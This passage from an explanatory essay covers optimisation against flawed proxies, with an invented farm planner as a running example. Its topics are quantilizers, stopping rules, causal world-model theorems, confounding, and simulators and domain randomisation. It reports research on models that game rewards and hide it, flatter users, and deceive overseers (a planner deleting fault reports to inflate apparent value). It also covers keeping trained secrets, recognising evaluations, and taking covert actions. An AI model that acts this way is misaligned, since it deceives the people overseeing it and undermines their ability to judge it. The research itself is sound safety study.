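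The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised system's answers have moved from the original system's. When the optimiser generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gain in true score was close to

d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, from about 1.2 for ten answers to 2.4 for a thousand, this kind of search takes a long time to do damage. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the fall.

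These experiments used models from 2022 and took their true score from another model. Later research has looked at real users and real tasks. Neth, citing work from 2025, reports that language models trained on human feedback become sycophantic and deceptive because users like it. He adds that models also game the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and hide it. These findings show that optimisers still exploit errors in their objectives, but they don't trace a curve with a peak, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop.

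Developers commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a 2024 proof by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that this can fail if rewards have a heavy tail. A model can then behave normally almost always but very occasionally give an answer with an enormous error in its favour, which earns it an arbitrarily high reward with a small penalty, even though the true value is low. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in the reward models they tested, which is reassuring for those models but doesn't cover other sources of reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in practice.

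### Choosing at random from the better plans

If a very thorough search is dangerous, a designer could limit it. Jessica Taylor proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer needs a baseline, such as the plans people tend to choose, weighted by how often they choose them. It ranks these plans by the objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its baseline weight.

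The bound on harm follows in three steps.

1. Let D(a) be the probability that the baseline picks plan a. If a is in the top fraction, the quantilizer picks it with probability D(a)/q, and otherwise with probability zero. A plan on the boundary falls somewhere in between.
2. So no plan is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline.
3. Expected harm is the sum over plans of the probability of each plan times its harm. If no plan has negative harm, multiplying every probability by at most 1/q multiplies the sum by at most 1/q.

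If baseline plans cause a disaster once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 1,000 times. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are dangerous or why. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may choose, every time, a plan that people would pick only once in a billion times.

The loss in performance from quantilizing can be modest. If the baseline plans' scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 plans averages 3.2. The loss is much larger when a few plans are far better than the rest.

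The bound is useful only if the baseline's risk is still acceptably low after being multiplied by 1/q. Suppose the farmers emptied the well in one season out of a hundred, and those seasons had the highest yields. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then empty the well every time without violating the bound, which would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

The harm measured for the baseline must also match the harm its plans would cause if the quantilizer chose them. The farmers may have watered heavily only where they knew the ground drained well, and never flooded a field. A planner that orders heavy watering equally often but doesn't know which fields drain well could flood many of them. The baseline would look harmless in the records, so the calculation would start from too low an estimate of harm.

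Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee, and MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses separately at each of three steps, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline. Treating the whole sequence as one plan keeps that limit at 10 times, but requires a baseline distribution over whole sequences.

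Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the requirement that hidden effects are only harmful. If half the baseline plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden loss of 1,000, the average hidden effect is zero, but the half that scores highest on the objective could be the plans with the losses. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, copying the baseline is the only strategy with a guarantee. If hidden effects have an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee.

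Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. One objective rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a learner that maximised it fell over. On all three tasks, the maximisers scored well on the flawed objective but did poorly on the true one, where the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at a driving task and at pinball, the one task where the theory gave them a guarantee. A shortage of data may explain part of the pinball result, since Carey had only 380 recorded games and the top hundredth was about four.

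### Stopping early and planning for the worst

A designer can also let the optimiser search the full range of plans but stop it before it reaches the highest score. Neth suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse, after which the designer looks for a better proxy and starts again. The designer doesn't have to measure the true goal exactly, but does have to notice whether results are getting closer to it or further away. In the earlier recommendation example, a designer who noticed the fall too late could have lost the whole improvement.

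The method doesn't guarantee improvement, because the true goal's value may fall from the first step. It also doesn't guarantee the best outcome, since that value might have recovered if the search had continued. Stopping may also be difficult. Neth mentions that institutions can have legal reasons to continue, and that an AI system may not let people switch it off.

Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), give a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true goal. They represent the objective and the true goal as directions and assume a limit on the angle between them. The optimiser continues only while its next change would improve every goal within that angle of the objective. If the limit is correct, performance on the true goal never falls. But the designer has to know the limit in advance, and a cautious guess makes the optimiser stop while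 large gains remain.

Worst-case choice compares plans by how badly they could turn out. In Ben-Haim's version, the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the plan that can withstand the largest error and still meet it. If the farm needs 16 tonnes, schedule A, with its estimate of 18 and error of 2, can withstand an error of one standard deviation, while schedule B can withstand two, so B is safer. If the farm needs 17.5 tonnes, only A's estimate is above the minimum, so the planner should choose A, even though it is riskier. This method requires the relative size of each plan's error, but not a full probability distribution.

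A designer can also score each plan by its worst result across several proxies. Neth points out that this still fails if all the proxies omit the same thing.

| Method | What it gives up | What somebody must know |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Plans better than the baseline's top fraction | How to sample the baseline, and how much harm it does on average |
| Stopping when the true goal falls | Any improvement after a temporary dip | Whether the true goal is rising or falling, without much delay |
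| Stopping by an angle limit | Gains that remain when the rule stops the search | The largest possible angle between objective and true goal |
| Worst-case choice | Some expected performance | The possible errors or goals, and the minimum acceptable result |

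## Can a capable optimiser discover the missing variable itself?

Every method for limiting a search requires someone to know something about the errors, such as how much harm the baseline does. An optimiser that could find the missing variables itself would need less of this help. Whether it can find a variable depends partly on whether that variable affects its score.

### Adapting to change requires a causal model

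A thermostat controls a room's temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts it with an agent that keeps succeeding after those mechanisms change. Such an agent would need a model of what each mechanism does. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller has a fixed response to each state, and that response could be the same for every state. People often cite the theorem for the stronger claim that every good controller must model its system.

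Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result closer to that idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent makes a single decision to maximise a known utility function. A causal graph describes the environment, and the graph's variables include every common cause, even those the agent can't see.

A shift changes one or more variables in this environment, each by a rule that ignores the values of the other variables. For example, it might fix a variable at one value, add the same amount to every value, or swap "yes" and "no". A mixture applies one shift with some probability and another shift otherwise. Hiding one of the agent's observations also counts as a shift, but adding new variables or changing the utility function does not.

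The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain afterwards. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to assess these patients' risks without trying out random decisions.

Regret is the gap between the best possible expected utility and what the agent achieves. Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift and every mixture of shifts. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient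 for finding policies with low regret.

### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose the planner on the invented farm must choose between rice and wheat. Rice is worth one point more than wheat if the ground is wet, and one point less if it is dry. The planner cannot see whether the ground is wet, and its choice of crop does not affect the ground. An outsider wants to know p, the probability that the ground is wet when someone sets the rain to heavy. The true value is 0.8.

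1. The outsider tells the planner that the rain is heavy. Rice's average lead over wheat is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or 0.6, so the planner chooses rice.
2. The outsider tells it that someone has drained the ground, which is now dry whatever the rain. The planner chooses wheat.
3. The outsider mixes the two shifts, with heavy rain at probability q and drainage at probability 1 − q. Rice's lead is now q(2p − 1) − (1 − q).
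4. The outsider varies q until the choice flips, which happens at q = 0.625.
5. At that point the lead is zero, so 2p − 1 = (1 − q)/q = 0.6, and p = 0.8.

The outsider then repeats the procedure with light rain. If the answer is 0.3, rain must affect the ground, because setting the rain to a different value changed the probability. The outsider recovers the whole graph by working backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time.

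If the planner's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may choose either crop whenever the difference between them is less than 0.1. The flip could then come anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the outsider can infer only that p is between about 0.73 and 0.89.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem establishes what a robust agent must have learned, but it does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data cannot identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot adapt to all these shifts. The farm's old records fit two causal graphs that imply opposite watering decisions, so no planner, however capable, could become robust in this sense from those records alone.

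The condition is also very demanding, since the agent must cope with shifts in every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model. They also assume that the decision does not affect the variables that feed into the utility. This is true of choosing between rice and wheat, but not of watering, which changes the soil's moisture. They expect the result to extend to such cases but have not proved it. The words "almost all" exclude only finely balanced problems, such as one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

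The most important limit for missing variables is that the recovered model covers only the causes of the agent's utility. If groundwater has no effect on yield, a planner could have zero regret after every shift without knowing anything about groundwater. High capability therefore gives us some reason to expect an optimiser to know about hidden influences on its score, but no reason to expect it to know about values the score omits.

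### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

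Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices determine P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, and 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001.

This proof also uses either-or choices. On the invented farm, the owners could ask the planner to commit to either at most k breakdowns in the pump's next 100 overnight runs or more than k. A competent planner commits to the more likely result, so the value of k at which it switches reveals how often the pump breaks down. The method cannot recover such probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, and the paper proves that no other method can. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered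 the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

This theorem is less relevant to missing variables than the 2024 one, because the agent can already see everything. Pursuing many goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many shifts. A planner that can predict tomorrow's leaf colour and soil moisture does not need to know whether one causes the other. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

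*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, but this does not necessarily mean that an optimal agent knows a world it cannot see. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the agent may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has, and after one initial choice it can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the hidden world. The planner has a goal of this type, since its objective depends only on the weighbridge reading. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related theorem for agents whose regret is low on average, which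 is a more realistic requirement than low regret in every case.

### Why reward may not reveal a confounder

These theorems do not explain how an optimiser would acquire its causal model. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) shows why reward may not be enough to learn the correct one. Suppose a hidden variable C causes both X and Y, X has no effect on Y, and a learning algorithm receives a reward that depends only on X and Y. If the algorithm can represent a model in which X causes Y, that false model explains their correlation as well as the true one does, so the reward provides no evidence against it. If the false model also happens to produce right answers, the reward reinforces it.

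In the other half of this separation theorem, the learner also records what happens when it sets X itself. It finds that Y does not respond, so any model with a false arrow from X to Y keeps making wrong predictions, and the learner starts looking for a hidden common cause. With enough interventions, it narrows the possibilities to the true graph and any others that its experiments cannot distinguish from it. This works only if the usual causes of X do not influence how the learner sets it and no causal effects cancel out exactly.

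The theorem is more about where the data come from than about reward. An agent that sets X at random and remembers doing so can learn from its rewards alone that X has no effect. The problem arises if someone else chose X, as in the farm's records, or if the learner loses track of which values it set. The second case is probably why one of Ashton's algorithms kept pressing the barometer button.

Chang and Geng simulated both learners for 500 rounds. The learner that used only outcomes reached 99% confidence in the false arrow and had a total regret of 349. The learner with interventional evidence reduced its confidence in the arrow to 1% within about 50 rounds and had a total regret of 9. A version of the second learner that did not retain evidence between rounds had a total regret of 67. They built the simulation to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it illustrates the theorem but does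 not show how often real problems satisfy those assumptions.

On the invented farm, the planner could toss a coin for each of 100 fields to choose heavy or light watering, so that about half get each. It again starts with a probability of 30% that soil is a hidden common cause. Suppose the results match the true rates, with 25 good harvests from 50 heavily watered fields and 30 from 50 lightly watered ones. These results are about 19 times as likely if soil is a hidden common cause as if it is not, so the probability rises to 89%, and the planner switches to light watering. The experiment yields about five fewer good harvests than watering all 100 fields lightly. Switching all 200 fields from heavy to light watering gains about 20 good harvests a year.

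### The greedy casino

A randomised experiment can also hide useful information. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines. Which machine gamblers choose depends, without their noticing, on whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino has programmed the machines to detect both factors and pay out less on the machine the gambler is likely to choose. The four combinations of these factors are equally common.

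| Gambler and lights | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights steady | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights steady | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random finds that each machine pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Both sets of results suggest that the choice of machine makes no difference.

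But gamblers can do much better by treating their own inclination as evidence. Someone inclined to play machine 1 must be in the first or last row of the table, where machine 1 pays out 15% of the time on average and machine 2 pays out 45%. These averages are reversed for someone inclined to play machine 2, so gamblers should always play the machine they are not inclined to play. This gives the best odds in every row, so a gambler who could observe both hidden factors would do no better.

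To learn this rule, an agent notes its inclination before acting, chooses a machine at random, and compares the machines' payouts separately for each inclination. This lets it estimate a counterfactual, such as how machine 2 would have paid out for someone who was about to play machine 1. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) develop this into a general criterion for agents that have biases of their own or face an adversary, and examine the trade-off it creates between optimality and autonomy.

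The method stops working if the inclination no longer reflects the hidden factors. A casino that noticed gamblers switching machines could reprogram the payouts, and an agent that trained itself to want the better machine would lose the signal it had been using.

On the invented farm, the farmers' inclinations are the useful ones because they indicate soil quality. If a farmer would have watered a field heavily, the soil is good four times out of five. The planner could ask the farmers how much they would have watered each field and use their answers in place of a soil survey. Light watering is best on both soils here, so the answers would not change the plan, but they would be useful on a farm where the two soils needed different treatment.

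### Testing language models

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much confounding harms the predictions of a model that learns from sequences of events. The model's mean squared error rose from 0.043 without confounding to 16.309 with the strongest confounding tested, while the error of a model that had the true causal graph stayed near 0.040. The advantage of causal modelling fell from 0.254 to 0.132 when the observed action revealed more about the hidden confounder. This fits the casino example, where the gambler's inclination can be used in place of the missing variables.

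Experiments helped to find the graph. The researchers scored the recovered arrows with F1, which is 1 if the system finds every true arrow and proposes no false ones. The score rose from 0 to 0.889 with more evidence from interventions. That is a good result, but it measures how well a system uses interventions, not how well it chooses informative ones.

Even a correct graph helps little if the agent does not use it. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, highlighting the agent's current goal without changing the graph raised its success rate from 45% to 75% when it had the true graph, and from 45% to 60% when it had a graph it had discovered.

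Chang and Geng tested whether language models notice confounders in written questions. They used 1,360 scenarios designed so that reasoning from correlation gives the wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo made this mistake in 12.5% of them and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. When the researchers asked only "Are you sure?", GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its mistakes and GPT-5.2 corrected 25%. When the researchers told the models they were wrong and criticised the causal reasoning, for instance by naming a confounder, the figures rose to 91% and 78%.

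Part of this improvement came from telling the models that they were wrong. In a separate test without that hint, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 56% of its mistakes after causal criticism and 34% after criticism without the causal terms. In another comparison, GPT-5.2 did about equally well with either kind. These models are no longer the strongest available, so the error rates may be out of date. More importantly, a model that can spot a confounder in a short description may still fail to suspect one that nobody has described. The questions also did not allow the models to run experiments.

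### When people see less than the optimiser

An optimiser may also have access to a variable that the people judging it lack. This can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people who see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and judge the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. A designer who ignores the fact that people see only part of what happened trains the system to maximise apparent value instead of true value.

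The overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparison with a reference policy:

- In deceptive inflation, the system makes people overestimate it more, and so appears to do better.
- In overjustification, the system makes people underestimate it less, but at the expense of true value.

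Suppose the invented planner waters a field each night and succeeds on 80% of nights. A success is worth 10 to the owners and a failure nothing, so the true value averages 8. The owners see only a log, which reports any faults, and they assume that a night without a reported fault was a success. Deleting the fault reports would be deceptive inflation, because it would raise the apparent value to 10 while the true value stayed at 8.

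Now suppose the standard log doesn't record success or failure, and the owners assume that half the nights fail, so the apparent value is 5. The planner can produce a detailed report that proves what happened, but writing it takes time and lowers the true value to 7. The planner engages in overjustification when it writes the report to raise the apparent value from 5 to 7, although the owners would have been better off without it.

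Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of two failures compared with a truly optimal policy: more overestimation or less underestimation. The gap between a policy's apparent and true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. This gap must be larger for the suboptimal policy, because its apparent value is at least as high as the optimal policy's and its true value is lower.

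A designer who knows exactly what people can see and what they believe about the rest can sometimes work out the true values from their feedback. For example, owners who knew that the planner deleted fault reports would not take a clean log as proof of success. But Lang and colleagues also show that in some cases, different true values would produce the same feedback, so even a designer with a perfect model of people's beliefs could not tell which values are right.

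### Asking the optimiser what it knows

A more direct approach is to train the system to tell people about the variables they cannot see. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), explains why this is difficult. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that everything looks normal. The system's internal model may represent the theft, because it has to predict what the camera will show.

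Suppose the designers train a second program, the reporter, to read the system's internal model and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can check its answers only when people can tell what happened. One possible reporter gives the answer represented in the internal model, while another predicts what a person watching the camera would say. Both give the same answers in every case the designers can check, so training does not favour the first. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the designers most need an accurate answer.

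Richens and colleagues propose their theorem as part of a solution because it guarantees that people can extract an accurate model from a capable enough agent's choices. However, the guarantee covers only environments that the agent fully observes. Richens and Everitt's recovery method allows for variables hidden from the agent, but the person using it must know which variables exist and be able to describe shifts in them. Someone who had never thought of soil quality could not ask the planner what it would do if the soil changed. These methods seem most useful when people already suspect a variable matters and want to know what effect it has.

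In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation on language models they had trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Many of the techniques helped another model guess the secret, and one of the most effective was to write the opening words of the secret-keeping model's answer and let it continue. The researchers could measure success because they had chosen the secrets, whereas a designer who does not know the missing variable cannot check the guesses in this way.

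## What can a simulation show before a plan is used?

Designers who don't know which variables their planner leaves out can still test its plan in a simulator, a program that predicts what would happen if someone carried the plan out. Testing a farming plan this way puts no crops at risk, and a computer can simulate thousands of seasons overnight. But a simulator is also a model, and its builders may have left out the same variables that are missing from the planner.

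### Testing a plan in a simulator

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Build a model of the part of the world that the plan affects, and set its parameters from measurements.
2. Run the plan in the model and record the result.
3. Run it again under other conditions, such as a dry spring or a broken pump.
4. Compare the model's predictions with real observations that nobody used to build it.
5. Correct the model where they differ, and repeat.

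*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure for training robots. The first step is to design a simulation that represents every variable relevant to the task, but designers can't do this for a variable they haven't thought of. Comparing the simulation with reality may reveal that a variable is missing, but only if the real observations include situations where it matters.

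Suppose the owners of the invented farm buy a crop simulator that models rain, temperature, pests and pump failures but not salt in the soil. Their well water contains a little dissolved salt, which stays behind when the crop takes up the water. Winter rain always washed out the salt left by the farmers' watering, so salt never affected the recorded yields. The planner's new schedule uses more water than the farmers ever did, and leaves more salt than the rain can wash out. The simulator predicts an average yield of 17 tonnes per field a year, with a standard deviation of 2, but on the real farm the average falls by half a tonne a year, to 12 tonnes after ten years.

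The owners check the simulator against three seasons of the farmers' records that its builders never saw, and its predictions are accurate. They then run the schedule through 100 simulated seasons, which gives an average yield with a standard error of 0.2 tonnes. Running 10,000 seasons reduces the standard error to 0.02 tonnes, but this only makes the estimate of what the simulator predicts more precise. The prediction for the tenth year is still wrong by five tonnes, because every run uses the same salt-free soil.

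The simulator could still help the owners avoid other mistakes, because it would show if a schedule drowned the crop in wet springs or failed whenever the pump broke down in July.

### How optimisers exploit a simulator's mistakes

Leaving salt out of the simulator would do no harm if the owners used the simulator only to predict yields under the farmers' usual watering. The omission becomes dangerous when the planner uses the simulator to search for schedules. Extra water does no lasting damage to the simulated soil, so the search favours schedules that would badly damage the real soil.

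*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the optimiser's curse also affects simulators. A systematic error in the simulator is worse, because the optimiser can exploit it in every run.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, documented a case in Habitat, a simulator for robots that find their way around buildings. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it. Many game engines work this way because it makes movement smoother for human players. The trained robots learned to cut corners by sliding. Habitat measured each move as a straight line, so some of their recorded paths went through walls and were shorter than any possible route. A real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact, and these policies failed badly on real robots.

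To measure how well a simulator predicts real performance, researchers scanned a laboratory room in 3D and tested nine navigation systems both in the scan and on a real robot, with 405 runs in each. Nearly all the systems succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates in the room varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The researchers then varied the amount of random error in the simulated robot's movements and whether it could slide along obstacles it hit. With both sliding and movement error turned off, the correlation rose to 0.844.

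Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that best matched the results they already had for the same nine systems in the same room, so the correlation could well be lower for other systems or in other rooms. The best setting had no movement error, which is odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. They suggest that their model of the error may not have matched the real conditions. In that case, including an inaccurate model of a real error made the simulator less useful than leaving the error out.

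In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including several that exploited their objectives or broke the intended limits of their training environments. They draw the accounts from many areas of machine learning and argue that modern language models can make these failures worse. However, anecdotes can't show how often such failures happen.

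### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation tries to make such exploits unprofitable by training a policy in many versions of a simulator.

1. The designer lists features of the simulator whose real values are uncertain, such as friction, the weight of a load or the lighting.
2. The designer chooses a range or a probability distribution for each feature.
3. Before each training run, the computer draws a value for every feature at random.
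4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score over these runs.
5. The designer tries the policy on the real system.

A trick that works only at one exact level of friction will fail in most versions of the simulation and lower the policy's average score. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes the hope that a policy that does well in every version will also do well in reality. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) gives this some theoretical support by proving that, for certain classes of simulators, the policy's shortfall against the best possible real-world policy grows more slowly than the length of the task. The proof does not apply if the real environment lies outside the class.

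The choice of ranges matters a lot. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found in *Active Domain Randomization* that drawing values uniformly can produce mediocre policies with erratic results. They got better policies by training more often on the most informative versions of the simulation. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) instead adjusts the distribution of values according to how well the policies score on the real system. This requires real trials, but fewer than training on the real system from the start.

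Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, tested a related idea on a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a neural network on recordings of random play until it could imitate the game, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. A setting called temperature controlled how random the imitation was. This adds noise to a single simulator, whereas ordinary domain randomisation draws new physical parameters for each run. The scores are the average number of time steps the player survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

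| Temperature in training | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At low temperatures, the player scored almost perfectly in the imitation but slightly worse than random play in the real game. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed the player moving in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, or put out fireballs as they formed. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made these movements unreliable, so the player had to learn to dodge. Scores in the real game still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 at a temperature of 1.15.

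Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between a policy's simulated and real scores the performance gap. The gap shrinks from 1,893 at the lowest temperature to 21 at the highest, but the best real score occurs at a temperature of 1.15, where the gap is 174. A small gap means that the simulator predicts the policy's real score well, but that score may still be low. The designer also needs scores from the real game to find the best temperature.

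### Which hidden variables does randomisation cover?

On the invented farm, randomisation would help with some of the planner's missing variables and do nothing about others.

| Hidden variable | In the simulator? | Effect of randomising |
|---|---|---|
| How often the pump fails | Yes, but nobody knows the true rate | The planner finds a schedule that copes with a range of rates |
| Soil quality in each field | Yes, but the planner can't observe it | The planner finds the watering that is best on average across soils |
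| A plague of beetles worse than any in the simulator | Only in milder forms | The schedule may or may not cope |
| Salt | No | There is nothing to vary |
| The value of groundwater to the owners | The water level may be, but the score ignores it | The planner still empties the well |

Even the soil row depends on the simulator having the right effect of water on each soil. If its builders estimated that effect from the farmers' confounded records, varying the weather would not correct it.

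Adding noise to a simulation can protect against some errors that nobody has listed. Ha and Schmidhuber's imitation game didn't track the number of monsters correctly, yet players trained in the noisier versions did well in the real game. This probably works best when the missing variable acts like a random disturbance. Salt is different because it builds up each year as a result of the plan itself. Wear causes a similar problem in robots, and Aljalbout and colleagues list it, along with temperature changes, among the effects that simulators often leave out. A policy tested on a simulated robot whose joints never wear may work at first, then lose accuracy as the real joints wear.

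### How well do simulated results transfer?

By 2025, simulation had become a standard way to train some kinds of robot. Aljalbout and colleagues describe four-legged robots that learned in simulators to cross difficult terrain, and racing drones that outperformed human champions. Simulators can now run thousands of robots in parallel. Soft objects, physical contact, variations in material and realistic images remain difficult to simulate.

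Researchers have also built simulators to evaluate robots trained on real data. The *X2Real* benchmark (2026) uses a simulated copy of a real test booth, including its lighting, to test a policy trained without simulated data. *X2Real* reports a correlation of 0.84 between real and simulated scores. The policy succeeded at putting a spoon into a bowl every time in reality and 80% of the time in simulation, but it did the task differently in each. A simulator can therefore get a success rate roughly right without reproducing how the robot achieves it, which would matter if one way of picking up the spoon damaged the table.

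Simulated results correlate better with real ones when the simulation copies the particular setting. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared the two on four robot tasks. With a general-purpose benchmark the correlation was −0.475, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. With a simulation designed to match the real conditions, it was 0.895. However, *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2022 suggestion that less detailed simulation can improve real-world navigation, and still recommends testing on physical robots.

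### AI agents that recognise a test

People who test a policy in a simulation of a farm or a robot assume that it will follow the same rules outside the simulation. But a language model acting as an agent may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so the test may not show how it will behave in use.

Apollo Research tests AI models for covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging a task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which describes its work with OpenAI, includes results from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. This measure could have missed cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.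 The result also comes from a single run, and other models may change more or less.

The same project trained models to follow rules against deception. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while explicit reasoning about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Apollo Research also altered o3's reasoning and found that thinking about being evaluated made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. But the models often misjudged what a test was for, and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed correctly.

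More realistic tests are harder for an agent to recognise as tests, but their designers need to be careful about what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some test environments were connected to real systems, although people had assumed they were isolated.

### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

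A plan can have a good average score over many simulated worlds and still do terribly in some of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research institute RAND developed a method called robust decision making, which searches for those worlds.

1. The planners choose a plan and say what would count as failure.
2. They list what they are unsure about, such as future rainfall or population growth. They don't have to say how likely each possibility is.
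3. They run the plan in a simulator under many combinations of these conditions.
4. They use statistical methods to find the combinations that the failures have in common.
5. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, run it again and compare what each version gives up.

The number of runs varies widely. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California ran its planning model over many thousands of combinations and then looked for clusters in the results. Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013) used a simpler version of this method, with just over 50 futures, for the El Dorado Irrigation District in California's Sierra Nevada foothills, in *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*.

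If the future climate resembled the past and the expected new water supplies arrived, the district's plan was 100% reliable in the west of its area and 94% reliable in the east. Reliability was much lower in many other futures. In the west, the plan depended mainly on one project's new supplies, whatever happened to the climate or the population. In the east, it could fail even with the new supplies if conditions were only slightly drier than the historical record. Using water more efficiently in towns and building more surface storage reduced some of these risks.

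Groves and colleagues could tell the district much more than a single reliability figure would have. The western problem gave the district reason to monitor one project, while the eastern problem showed how vulnerable a plan was if it relied on the past climate continuing. With this method, unlike domain randomisation, people see where the plan fails before deciding how to change it, and they can consider a condition even if nobody can estimate its probability.

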